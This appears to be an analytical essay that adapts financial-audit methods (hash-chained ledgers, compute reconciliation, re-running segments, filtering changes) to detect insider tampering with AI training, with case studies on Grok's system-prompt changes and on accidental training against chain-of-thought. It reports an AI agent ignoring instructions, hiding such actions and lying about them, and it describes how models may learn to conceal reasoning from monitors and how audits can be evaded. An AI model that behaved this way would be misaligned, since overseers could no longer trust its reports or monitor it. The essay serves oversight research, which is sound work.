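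Among the smaller American firms inspected every year, the rate fell from 52% to 18%, which would be unexpected if the regulator had favoured only the Big Four. Greater leniency towards all firms could also explain the fall, but then the slight rise at foreign members of global networks, which the PCAOB also inspects, would be odd. The comparison is imperfect because the PCAOB inspects different foreign firms from year to year.

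Regulators elsewhere have not reported a similar improvement. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members on their inspections of the largest international audit networks. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reported that findings rose by 1% in 2025, continuing an increase since 2022 in listed-company audits with at least one finding. Either the American firms made changes that their foreign affiliates did not, or American inspectors began to judge audits differently. The survey isn't specific to override, and each country's regulator chooses and judges audits in its own way.

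Enforcement also slowed in the United States. In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over auditing failures before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five more under Botic. The cases under Williams accounted for $17.3 million of the year's $17.6 million in penalties, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. The slowdown is consistent with a less assertive regulator, but a change of leadership alone can delay cases, and the number of penalties doesn't show how inspectors judged the audits.

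The improvement is probably at least partly real, since it began in 2024 under a board that nobody accused of being lenient. It is still unclear how much of the further fall in 2025 reflects better auditing. When the PCAOB published its results for all firms in October 2026, Logothetis said the board was still working to identify the causes. The draft reports would help settle this, because they would show whether the board had removed findings. Audit firms are free to show the drafts to their clients' audit committees, and the blog post urges those committees to ask for them.

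Later rates may be harder to compare with earlier ones. In April 2026, Logothetis said inspectors should use audit firms' own assessments to identify risky clients (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). This could help inspectors find problems the firms already know about, but it could also give the firms some influence over which audits the inspectors choose.

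### One restatement in 312 audits

Audit firms point out that a deficiency rarely means the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the American audit profession, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that in 2025, only one of 312 inspected audits led to a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

One restatement in 312 audits (0.3%) is reassuring, but less so than it appears. Only the audits with a Part I.A deficiency show how often inadequate evidence conceals a misstatement. The 312 audits are probably those inspected at the six largest firms, since inspectors reviewed parts of 780 audits altogether. If so, about 40 of them had such a deficiency, and one restatement in 40 is 2.5%.

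A restatement also requires somebody to discover the error. When an inspection finds inadequate work, the same audit firm usually does the additional work, and it would be embarrassed to find that its opinion was wrong. If a manager has hidden a fraud well, the additional work may miss it too.

A group of 40 companies is also too small to show whether the neglected procedures matter. If 1 company in 100 seriously falsifies its accounts, the chance that none of 40 randomly chosen companies is doing so is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. Even if the auditors of all 40 had performed no fraud procedures, there would most likely have been no fraud for them to miss.

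### How often auditors find fraud

Auditors rarely identify fraud directly through ordinary procedures, according to the consultancy Ankura, writing about British audits in *Fraud Risk, The Failure To Prevent Fraud* (2026). Ankura gives no figure and advises companies on investigations, so this is a practitioner's impression. It says that once a whistleblower or an internal investigation has raised a suspicion, the audit may lead to deeper scrutiny, a formal investigation and disclosure. WorldCom partly fits this pattern, since its internal auditors found the false entries.

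Even an accurate count of who uncovered known frauds would be hard to interpret. If an auditor questions a false entry and the company removes it before publishing its accounts, the public may never hear of it. A manager who expects the auditor to examine large year-end entries may decide not to make a false one. Omitting these successes from the count would make auditors look less effective than they are, while omitting frauds that nobody discovers would have the opposite effect.

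### Poor execution and the limits of the procedures

An auditor can miss a fraud by performing a procedure badly, or because the procedure could not have detected it. Inspections mainly reveal bad performance. If an auditor tests journal entries properly and still misses the false ones, the file will look satisfactory and the inspector will report no deficiency.

If 100 companies had ledgers like the filtered one, and their auditors recognised only half of the false entries they examined, each auditor would have about a 54% chance of finding the fraud. If a quarter of the auditors did the test so badly that they found nothing, the other 75 would find the fraud at about 40 companies.

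If every auditor performed the test properly, they would find about 54 of the 100 frauds. The other 46 would go undetected, and inspectors would have no deficiency to report. If a quarter of the auditors still did the test badly, but the rest learned to recognise every false entry they examined, the competent auditors' chance of finding a fraud would rise to 81%, and they would find about 61. In this example, improving the judgment of competent auditors would help more than making every auditor follow the rules. The numbers are invented, and the result would reverse if enough auditors did the test badly.

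Poor execution is easier to correct. A firm can add a completeness test to its template, and inspectors can check for it the following year. The PCAOB also gives firms 12 months to fix weaknesses in their audit quality control systems, and it can publish its criticism if they fail. In 2024, it ruled on firms' fixes in response to 101 inspection reports, and in about a third of cases the firm had not fixed every problem. The PCAOB has delayed a new standard on these systems by a year, to 15 December 2026.

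Following the procedures more closely would help less against a manager who keeps every estimate within a reasonable range, or who alters the accounting software and erases the record of the change, because auditors need different evidence to detect these schemes. At Enron and Lehman, the auditors had much of the relevant evidence and did not act on it, and testing a larger sample would not have made them more willing to challenge their clients.

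## Building a complete and trustworthy record of a training run

An auditor would need a list of the changes a laboratory made to a model before testing them. A company's accountants can provide a general ledger, but the records of a training run are spread across several systems, which different teams maintain for their own purposes. The auditor would have to decide which of these records together could serve as a ledger, then check that nobody had altered them or left anything out.

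### The nearest equivalent to a ledger

A model's weights resemble account balances. Each training step starts from the current weights and changes them slightly, much as a journal entry changes a balance. The arithmetic test for missing journal entries therefore has a counterpart:

starting weights + all updates = final weights

This test takes far more work than the accounting one. A journal entry includes its amount, so the auditor only has to add. The size of a training update depends on the current weights, the batch of data, the settings and the optimiser state, which is information the training program carries over from earlier steps. To learn what an update should have been, an auditor has to perform the step again, so checking the whole sum this way means repeating the whole run.

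A laboratory could instead save every update for the auditor to add up, but each one might take up as much space as the model itself. The total would prove only that those updates led to the final weights, not what data had produced the updates.

A more useful ledger would have one entry for each segment of training between two checkpoints. The entry would identify both checkpoints and everything the laboratory used to get from the first to the second. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a similar record, called a training transcript, which consists of the training code and settings, the sequence of data batches, and periodic copies of the weights.

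### What a training run leaves behind

Laboratories probably produce most of this material already. The table lists the main records, including the reward code for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model produces answers, the code scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The last column lists the people most likely to have the necessary access, though this will vary between laboratories.

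| Record | What it can help prove | Who could probably alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Code commits (saved versions of the training code) | What the code said at a given time, and whose account changed it | Administrators of the code repository |
| Configurations | Which settings someone gave the run | Researchers on the run, unless the launch system keeps its own copy |
| Data lists | Which documents the run was supposed to use, and in what order | The data team |
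| Reward code | How the laboratory meant to score the model's answers | Researchers on the run and repository administrators |
| Approvals | That somebody's account agreed to a change | Administrators of the approval system |
| Job-scheduler logs | Which machines ran a job, when, and for how long | Infrastructure administrators |
| Checkpoints | What the weights were at a given step | Anyone who can write to the storage system |

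Most of these records describe what people intended. A configuration file, for example, can specify one data list while the program reads another. Only the checkpoints are direct evidence of what the training did to the model, but a checkpoint consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which data or reward code the laboratory used.

The records are more useful in combination. If the scheduler's records show that a job restarted at 2 a.m., and the configuration was changed a minute earlier without approval, the auditor can ask about the change. A researcher who wanted to hide it would need help from the people who run the scheduler. But a senior leader may be able to give orders to the researchers, the scheduler team and whoever approves changes.

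*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a longer list that also covers software libraries, the type of chip, driver versions and random seeds (the numbers from which a program generates its random choices). An auditor would need these details to repeat any part of the run.

### Making later changes visible

Computer scientists have good ways to detect whether someone has edited a record. These methods start with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

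In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses this formula for a training ledger, simplified slightly here:

new fingerprint = SHA-256(previous fingerprint, followed by the new entry)

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 1–1,000, data list A, reward code 1 | 4f2a |
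| 2 | Steps 1,001–2,000, data list A, reward code 2 | 91c7 |
| 3 | Steps 2,001–3,000, data list A, reward code 1 | d03b |

Suppose a research director used reward code 2 without authority and wants to hide it. She edits entry 2 to say "reward code 1". The fingerprint of the edited entry is 58ee, which doesn't match the 91c7 on record. She can replace 91c7 with 58ee, but then entry 3 no longer matches its own recorded fingerprint, which depended on 91c7. So she recalculates the fingerprint of entry 3 too and gets 2b90.

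The chain is consistent again, so an auditor who sees only the new version can't tell that it has changed, although one who received the fingerprint d03b before the edit can tell immediately. Somebody outside the director's control therefore has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. This takes little effort and need not give away secrets, because a fingerprint reveals almost nothing about a large file. In Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, the outside party receives only signed fingerprints while the data centre operator keeps the underlying records.

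Signatures help establish where an entry came from. The logging system signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* also proposes tying the signed statements to the finished model's fingerprint, so that nobody could attach a clean record to a different model. But a signature shows only which key was used, so a leader who can order the key's custodian to sign can get a valid signature on a false entry.

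None of this helps if the record was wrong from the start. A hash chain would have preserved WorldCom's false $560 million entry unchanged. Suppose the director has the launch program write "reward code 1" in entry 2 while the run uses reward code 2. The chain will still read 4f2a, 58ee, 2b90, and the auditor will receive the last fingerprint on time. The director could also run an extra segment after step 3,000 without recording it. In both cases, every fingerprint and signature would be valid. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that checking its ledger does not verify that the training was done correctly.

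### Reconciling computing time

An auditor could look for missing runs by checking computing time much as accountants check cash. Training needs specialised chips, and a laboratory that rents them receives a bill from another company. The hours on the bill should equal the hours in the laboratory's records.

Suppose a laboratory rents 20,000 chips for 30 days, which is 14.4 million chip-hours. Its records show 9.1 million for declared training runs, 3.8 million for serving customers, 0.9 million for small experiments, and 0.5 million for repairs and idle time. These add up to 14.3 million, so 100,000 chip-hours are unexplained.

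The gap is only 0.7% of the total, so an auditor who ignored differences below 1% would miss it. But it would be enough to run 1,000 chips for about four days. That could allow a good deal of extra training on an existing model, though it wouldn't produce a leading model from scratch. The reconciliation is therefore better at finding a large secret run than a small secret change to a declared run.

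A leader could also hide training by labeling it as other work, such as serving customers. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to detect this. It relies on a property that, according to the abstract, answering users' requests naturally has and frontier training cannot have. An auditor could use the method to check the label without seeing customers' data.

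If the laboratory owns its data centre, there is no outside bill for computing. Electricity use is a cruder substitute, since a chip uses power whatever the purpose of its work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes collecting evidence directly from the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips. This could show that declared machines did undeclared work, but the paper explicitly excludes undeclared machines from its scope. If a leader rented a second cluster through another company, the first cluster's records would still reconcile.

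### Linking each checkpoint to the one before

The auditor can also look for gaps within a run by comparing the checkpoint at the end of each segment with the one at the start of the next. Their fingerprints should match. If a laboratory trains the model for an extra day between two segments without declaring it, the fingerprints will differ.

To use this test, the auditor has to establish the opening balance, which for a training run is the starting weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who first trains a model on private data and then trains it on the declared data. Every link in the declared run would hold, but the run would have started from weights already trained on the private data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer can commit to a random seed before training. If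 the starting weights come from that seed, an auditor can regenerate them and confirm that the run started from an untrained model. If the run started from an existing model, the auditor also needs the record of how the laboratory made that model.

The last checkpoint in the record should match the model the laboratory uses or releases. Laboratories may compress a model before serving it, which changes its fingerprint, so the record would also need an entry for the compression.

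These links depend on honest descriptions of the training segments between checkpoints. If entry 2 falsely names reward code 1, its starting and ending checkpoints still match those in the neighbouring entries. The auditor has to repeat the segment to find out whether reward code 1 could have produced the ending checkpoint from the starting one.

### Re-running a segment

Researchers have studied this kind of test since 2021, when *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini, Choquette-Choo and colleagues) proposed it as a way for a company to prove that it had trained a model, for example after the model was stolen. The company saves checkpoints along with the data it used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the verifier rejects the record.

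Choi and colleagues widened the aim to "proof-of-training-data", any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. They also found a test that doesn't require re-running any training. A model temporarily fits recent training data unusually well, so a verifier can check whether a checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer listed. However, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that the test cannot reliably detect undeclared additional data, which a leader might use to influence a model secretly.

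Proof-of-learning needs its tolerance because two computers can start with the same weights, data and code and still finish with different weights. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Different types of chip divide the work differently and so add in different orders, and the tiny differences that result grow over thousands of steps.

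A wider tolerance leaves more room for a false record. Later researchers found that a dishonest developer could forge records that passed proof-of-learning checks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both resistance to forgery and use on very large models as unsolved problems.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the need for a tolerance in small models. The developer calculates with extra digits, rounds after each intermediate calculation, and records which way it rounded when the choice was close. The auditor copies those choices. Across three types of Nvidia chip, the auditor's weights then matched the developer's exactly, with at most about 25 corrections per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The larger of their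 two models, GPT-2, had 117 million parameters (individual weights), and its rounding records took about 20 megabytes per step. Saving its weights would have taken 2.78 gigabytes per step.

When a correct rerun reproduces the original results exactly, the developer and auditor can compare fingerprints instead of weights, which makes it easy to find where a run went wrong. Suppose an auditor repeats a run with 1,024 checkpoints and gets a different final model. The auditor compares the middle checkpoint. If it matches, the first difference is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first half. Repeating this within the remaining half locates the first segment that differs after ten comparisons in total. Srivastava and colleagues intend this to protect developers as well, because an auditor who alleges bad training has to identify the step.

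An auditor who has the same type of chip as the laboratory can avoid part of the problem. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report that forcing identical results added 1.6% to 8.2% to the running time of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. But very large models have to be split across many chips. With one common way of splitting them, the available settings for identical results reduced the speed of communication between chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think new software could avoid most of this loss.

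Storage is another constraint. The weights of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes, so saving them at 100 consecutive steps takes 81 terabytes. A laboratory would probably save checkpoints less often and let the auditor recalculate the steps between them, so each segment would take more computation to test.

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* notes that runs using learned reward models are difficult to replicate, and the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. The model generates the answers it learns from, sometimes with the help of a website or program that may respond differently later. If a laboratory saved the answers and their scores, an auditor could score a sample again with the declared reward code, which would often take much less computation than repeating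 the training. This would detect a secret change to the reward code, but it wouldn't prove that the model had produced those answers.

### How many segments to re-run

Repeating the entire run would roughly double its cost, so an auditor would normally choose a sample. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, of which 5 have false records, and the auditor re-runs 50 at random. The chance that all five false ones are among the 950 the auditor leaves out is:

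950/1000 × 949/999 × 948/998 × 947/997 × 946/996 ≈ 0.77

The auditor therefore has about a 23% chance of re-running at least one of them. For a 90% chance, the auditor would have to re-run about 37% of the segments. The table gives the results for other numbers of false segments.

| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of hitting one if the auditor re-runs 5% | Share to re-run for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
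| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 5 | 23% | 37% |
| 20 | 65% | 11% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 2% |

Random re-running thus works well for detecting widespread falsification but poorly for detecting a single brief change. If the run cost $100 million, re-running 5% of it would cost about $5 million, and 37% about $37 million. It is unclear how few segments a leader would need to falsify to change a model meaningfully. The number probably depends on what the leader wants to change and how late in the run they do it. An auditor could improve the odds of detection by choosing suspicious segments to re-run, as auditors do when they filter journal entries.

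The laboratory must not know which segments the auditor will choose until it can no longer change the record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the auditor sign the final fingerprint of the chain before anyone reveals the random number that determines the sample. WorldCom's staff, by contrast, knew in advance which accounts Andersen would review.

A mismatch would not prove cheating. Cankaya points out that a failed check could come from a random chip fault or an error in the checking software, and that a cheater could use this as an excuse. If faults caused a mismatch in 1 of every 1,000 honest segments, an auditor who re-ran 370 honest segments would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor could repeat the segment on other machines, which would clear a mismatch caused by the auditor's own chip but not one caused by a fault during the original run. The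 laboratory would need evidence of that original fault, such as an error log from that day.

A match is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the declared data, code and settings lead to the recorded weights. If a leader openly records an improper change to the reward code, every segment will match, and the auditor will still have to ask why the laboratory made the change.

### Checking without repeating the work outside

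Giving an auditor checkpoints and data may expose a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Some researchers have therefore tried to find ways for the laboratory to check itself that outsiders can trust.

In Liu and Sharma's system, software on the developer's own computers records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every update, adds it to a signed hash chain, and repeats about 1% of the updates during training. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. In tests on language models, it detected with near certainty data changes that were large enough, according to earlier research, to corrupt a model.

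Those tests spread the changes evenly over the run. If 1% of updates were checked, a change that affected only 10 updates would have about a 10% chance of being detected, and a change that affected 230 would have about a 90% chance. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that signs the record, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That is a strong assumption when the developer's leaders control both the computers and the engineers.

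A zero-knowledge proof requires less trust. It is a mathematical certificate that someone performed a calculation as specified, without revealing private inputs such as the weights. An outsider can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes much longer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

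Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to avoid most of this cost by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run. They would also have an auditor install devices that take fingerprints of the traffic between machines. Without this independent evidence, they argue, a developer could invent a consistent record of calculations that never took place. They estimate that the laboratory's own costs would rise by 2% to 10%, not counting the proofs, and that a usable prototype is about three years away.

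| Work | Who repeats or proves the training | Reported cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | An outside auditor repeats it | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus the audit | 117 million parameters |
| Liu and Sharma | The developer's computers repeat 1% of updates | Up to 1.19 times the training time | 2 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuning proofs in Xia and colleagues' review | The developer proves each step | About 1,000 times the step | 13 billion parameters |
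| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | The developer proves a random sample | 2–10% extra, estimated | Design only, with some parts measured at 7 billion |

Llama 3.1 is about 200 times the size of the largest model in Liu and Sharma's tests. The overhead of their method might not grow with model size, but large runs use more machines and divide the work in more complicated ways. An auditor today could more realistically ask for a hash chain, outside copies of its fingerprints and a reconciliation of computing time, none of which requires repeating any training.

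### What Anthropic plans to record

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a goal close to the first part of this. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), as updated on 19 October, aims for "comprehensive, centralized records" of all the company's critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. Anthropic wants to use AI to search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. One stated reason is to make sure that insiders, attackers or AI models have not manipulated its training.

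Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the purpose is to guard against sophisticated attackers who modify a model after training. In an audit, this would help link the last checkpoint to the model people use, a bit like agreeing the ledger with the published accounts. While developing the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, the stream of text fragments that its models read and produce. The signatures have already revealed one mismatch with an innocent cause, a fault that the company describes as extremely rare and benign.

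Central records would make completeness easier to test, because an auditor could compare the scheduler, the configurations and the checkpoints directly, but they could also make override easier if the same few people controlled all of them. The public version of the goal doesn't mention keeping copies outside the company. Sending an outsider the latest fingerprint every hour would take almost no effort, and it would prevent even the chief executive from rewriting last month's entries undetected.

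## Testing configuration and data changes as auditors test journal entries

An auditor with a complete record of a training run could look for suspicious changes much as auditors look for false journal entries. The population would be every configuration change the laboratory made while developing a model. As with journal entries, the auditor would have to choose which to examine.

### Translating the warning signs

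The main warning signs in the accounting standards have plausible counterparts in training, though the translations in this table are untested suggestions.

| Journal entry | Counterpart in training | Record that shows it | Likely innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who rarely posts entries made it | A research director edits reward code that her team normally maintains | Code commits, compared with each person's earlier changes | She is covering for someone on leave |
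| It uses a seldom-used account | Someone edits a data source or setting that nobody has touched for months | The edit history of that file | An old fault has only now caused trouble |
| Someone made it at or after the end of the period | Someone makes the change after the release freeze | Commit times and job-scheduler logs | A late test revealed a fault |
| It has little or no explanation | The change request is blank or reads "minor fix" | The change request and commit message | The researcher was in a hurry |
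| It bypassed the normal process | The change took effect without review, or the data arrived after the filters had run | Approvals, compared with the files the job loaded | It was an emergency repair |

A release freeze is the date after which a laboratory allows only urgent fixes to a model it is about to release. It resembles the end of an accounting period because leaders already know most of the test results, including how far the model fell short on any safety test it failed. But a laboratory can move its freeze more easily than a company can move the end of its financial year, so an auditor should note the date the laboratory first announced.

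The warning sign about round numbers doesn't translate, because researchers usually choose round settings anyway.

### From 40,000 changes to 120

Suppose a laboratory makes 40,000 changes in the six months before it releases a model, and 34,000 of them belong to experiments that never contributed to the model. Researchers try unusual settings in experiments to see what happens, and they often describe them in three or four words. If 30% of the experimental changes had at least one warning sign, the auditor would have 10,200 to examine, nearly all harmless.

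The auditor therefore starts with the 6,000 changes that reached the released model, which she identifies from the configurations and data lists that its training jobs loaded. Laboratories sometimes use one model to write training data for another. If an experimental model wrote some of the released model's data, she should also include the changes to the experimental model.

Next, she sets aside changes, such as edits to a progress chart, that can't plausibly affect what the model learns, how it behaves or how the laboratory tests it. This leaves 1,500 changes to reward code, data lists, filters, system prompts and safety tests. She sorts each change by what it touched rather than by its description, since anyone can describe an edit to the reward code as a new chart.

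She then applies the warning signs, keeping all 40 changes that skipped review, all 60 made after the freeze, and 50 that have at least two of the other signs. Thirty changes appear in two of these groups, so her short list has 120.

An auditor could examine all 120 changes on the short list. If four of the 40,000 changes were improper and three of those were on the list, she would see all three. A random sample of 120 from all 40,000 would have only about a 1.2% chance of including any of the four.

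The fourth would come from someone who knew the filters, made the change before the freeze, wrote a sensible description and found a friendly reviewer. If it was among the 1,380 changes the auditor left out at the last step, she would have about a 4% chance of selecting it by testing 60 of them at random. That is a poor chance of detection, but it may deter someone with a lot to lose.

### Examining the support for one change

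Suppose the short list includes a change made nine days after the freeze, in which a data engineer added 1,200 examples to the last stage of training. The auditor looks at four things.

The engineer opened the request 40 minutes after making the change. People do this in emergencies, but it means nobody approved the change beforehand.

**The reviewer.** The reviewer reports to the engineer and approved the request in two minutes, which is not long enough to read 1,200 examples.

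The stated purpose of the request is "fix refusals on tax questions". The auditor finds that 1,050 of the examples are about tax. The other 150 all criticise a proposed law on AI.

The auditor has the laboratory repeat the last training stage without the 1,200 examples, then compares the two models. The model trained with the examples refuses 3% of tax questions instead of 9%, so the examples do serve their stated purpose. But on 500 questions about the proposed law, the share of critical answers is also higher with them, at 41% instead of 22%. Two training runs can differ by chance, so she repeats the comparison a few times before relying on it.

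A reviewer who tested only the claimed effect would have approved this change. The auditor knew to ask about the law because she had read the data. She still doesn't know why the 150 examples are there. The engineer may have copied them from a business newsletter that covered both subjects, or someone senior may have asked for them. Her next step is to find out where they came from.

Anthropic has automated part of this work. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a Claude model reviews proposed code changes for problems such as mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. The company says this mainly helps with infrastructure code, because its researchers merge research code into the shared codebase less consistently. An improper change to a reward or an experiment could therefore escape this review more easily than a change to the network settings.

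### Changes made by AI agents

Some accounts that change code and data now belong to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic reports that staff use its model Claude Mythos Preview extensively as an agent, including in research and model training, although the model has no permission to manage access controls.

An auditor would need a list of agent accounts from the system that issues logins. She would also have to check whether any agents use an employee's login. If they do, the record may name an employee who never saw the change.

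To find out who is responsible for an agent's change, she could trace the commit back to the agent's account, then to the session where the change was made, and then to the instruction that began the session. If another agent gave that instruction, she continues until she reaches a person. For a task that runs every night, the responsible person is whoever approved the schedule. If the trail ends at a shared account or a missing log, she should treat the change as unexplained.

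The same trail can reveal that an approval was not independent, for example when the same researcher instructed both the agent that wrote a change and the agent that approved it.

The auditor can ask the agent why it made the change, but its answer is weak evidence. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions to get around a technical obstacle. It was dishonest about such actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of its outputs.

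Agents could also make override easier. WorldCom's managers needed employees to post the false entries, and some eventually refused. A leader who can give the same order to an agent may not need a human accomplice, so the auditor may have no uneasy junior employee to question. But the order would be in the session log, in the leader's own words, unless the leader could delete it.

### The changes to Grok's system prompt

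A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives its model before each conversation. Changing it doesn't require retraining the model and can affect every user at once. In 2025, xAI twice blamed an unapproved change to the system prompt for the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok.

In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He said the change was out of line with the company's values, and xAI reversed it after users reported it (The Decoder, 2025). He also said Musk "was not involved at any point" (Latin Times).

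If Babuschkin's account is accurate, a list of prompt changes that no second person had approved would have included this one. A former xAI engineer quoted by VentureBeat asked whether people could change the prompt without review. An auditor would ask the same question, because a missing control is a different problem from a control that someone bypassed. The change also favoured Musk, so an auditor would routinely check the employee's instructions and messages from that week for a possible motive. xAI's statements contain no evidence that a leader ordered the change.

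In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users on X asked about other things. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, according to Gizmodo. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This time the company said it had a control, but that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

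Software that compared the live prompt with the last approved version every few minutes would probably have caught the May change before most users woke up. A quarterly audit would have come too late to prevent the harm, but the auditor could have tested the company's explanation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The login records should identify the account that made the change, and the auditor could then ask how the account's owner got past the review and whether anyone had told them to make the change. Nothing xAI has published suggests that a leader ordered it.

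xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, according to IT-Online. Publication gives outsiders a copy that the company can't quietly rewrite, but somebody still has to check that the published prompt is the one in use.

Users noticed both changes quickly because the results were conspicuous. In February they could also read the offending instruction. If someone had produced a similar bias by adding examples to the training data, users would have had no such instruction to find.

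### When training departs from the stated practice

A laboratory may also break its own training rules by accident. The best recent examples concern a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Researchers read this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. If the reward code also gives lower scores to reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave those signs out. Laboratories therefore try to keep the reward code from using the chain of thought.

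Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had partly failed to do this with Mythos Preview. A technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a few science and engineering tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but considers some effect plausible.

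The AI safety group Redwood Research points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a separate, smaller error of this kind had already occurred in training Opus 4.6. That error affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing it.

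The five warning signs might not have flagged any of these errors. Neither account mentions an odd hour, a missing approval or an unusual author. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. The errors resemble false entries that accounting software posts automatically, because each item looks normal and the fault lies in how the program works.

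To find such a fault, an auditor could take a rule the laboratory has announced and check whether the training followed it. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of the inputs contained the chain of thought, the chance of seeing at least one would be:

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

For an error that affected 0.01% of inputs, the chance would be only about 1%, and the auditor would need roughly 23,000 examples for a 90% chance. Redwood also proposes an automatic test in which software alters only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes. If the reward changes, the reward code must be using text it should not have access to. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

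OpenAI searched all the records instead of a sample. It built a system to detect this kind of error and ran it over past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. It found that grader models had seen the chain of thought during the training of several recent models, including in 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much damage, partly because a measure of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning had stayed fairly constant.

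Redwood mostly agreed but identified a gap in the evidence. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 1 of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the goal without any change in OpenAI's measure. Redwood put the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%. It added that OpenAI's evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively. An auditor with access to the training record could look directly for attempts in which the model mentioned such a goal and was marked down.

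Both companies described these as mistakes, and there is no evidence otherwise. But someone who wanted to train a model to hide its reasoning could introduce the same kind of fault deliberately, and the files might look identical. An auditor who finds a departure from stated practice should ask when people first knew about it and what they did next. An error that continues for months after an engineer reports it to a leader is much more suspicious than one that nobody noticed.

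### Training has no double entry

A journal entry changes at least two accounts, so a manager who invents a sale must also invent a customer's debt, which will look odd when nobody pays it. But a training setting can be changed on its own. For example, someone can double the reward for agreeing with the user without having to change any other figure.

An auditor can recover a little of this protection for data, because examples can be counted:

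examples before + examples added − examples removed = examples after

Suppose a data list starts with 2,400,000 examples, and the approved changes add 18,000 and remove 3,000. The training job should read 2,415,000. If it reads 2,416,200, 1,200 examples arrived without a recorded change. Someone could swap examples without changing the total, but a fingerprint of each example would reveal the swap.

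The auditor cannot check reward code by counting items, but can compare the version that reviewers approved with the version that the job loaded. This would expose an unapproved edit, but not a harmful one that reviewers approved because they did not understand it.

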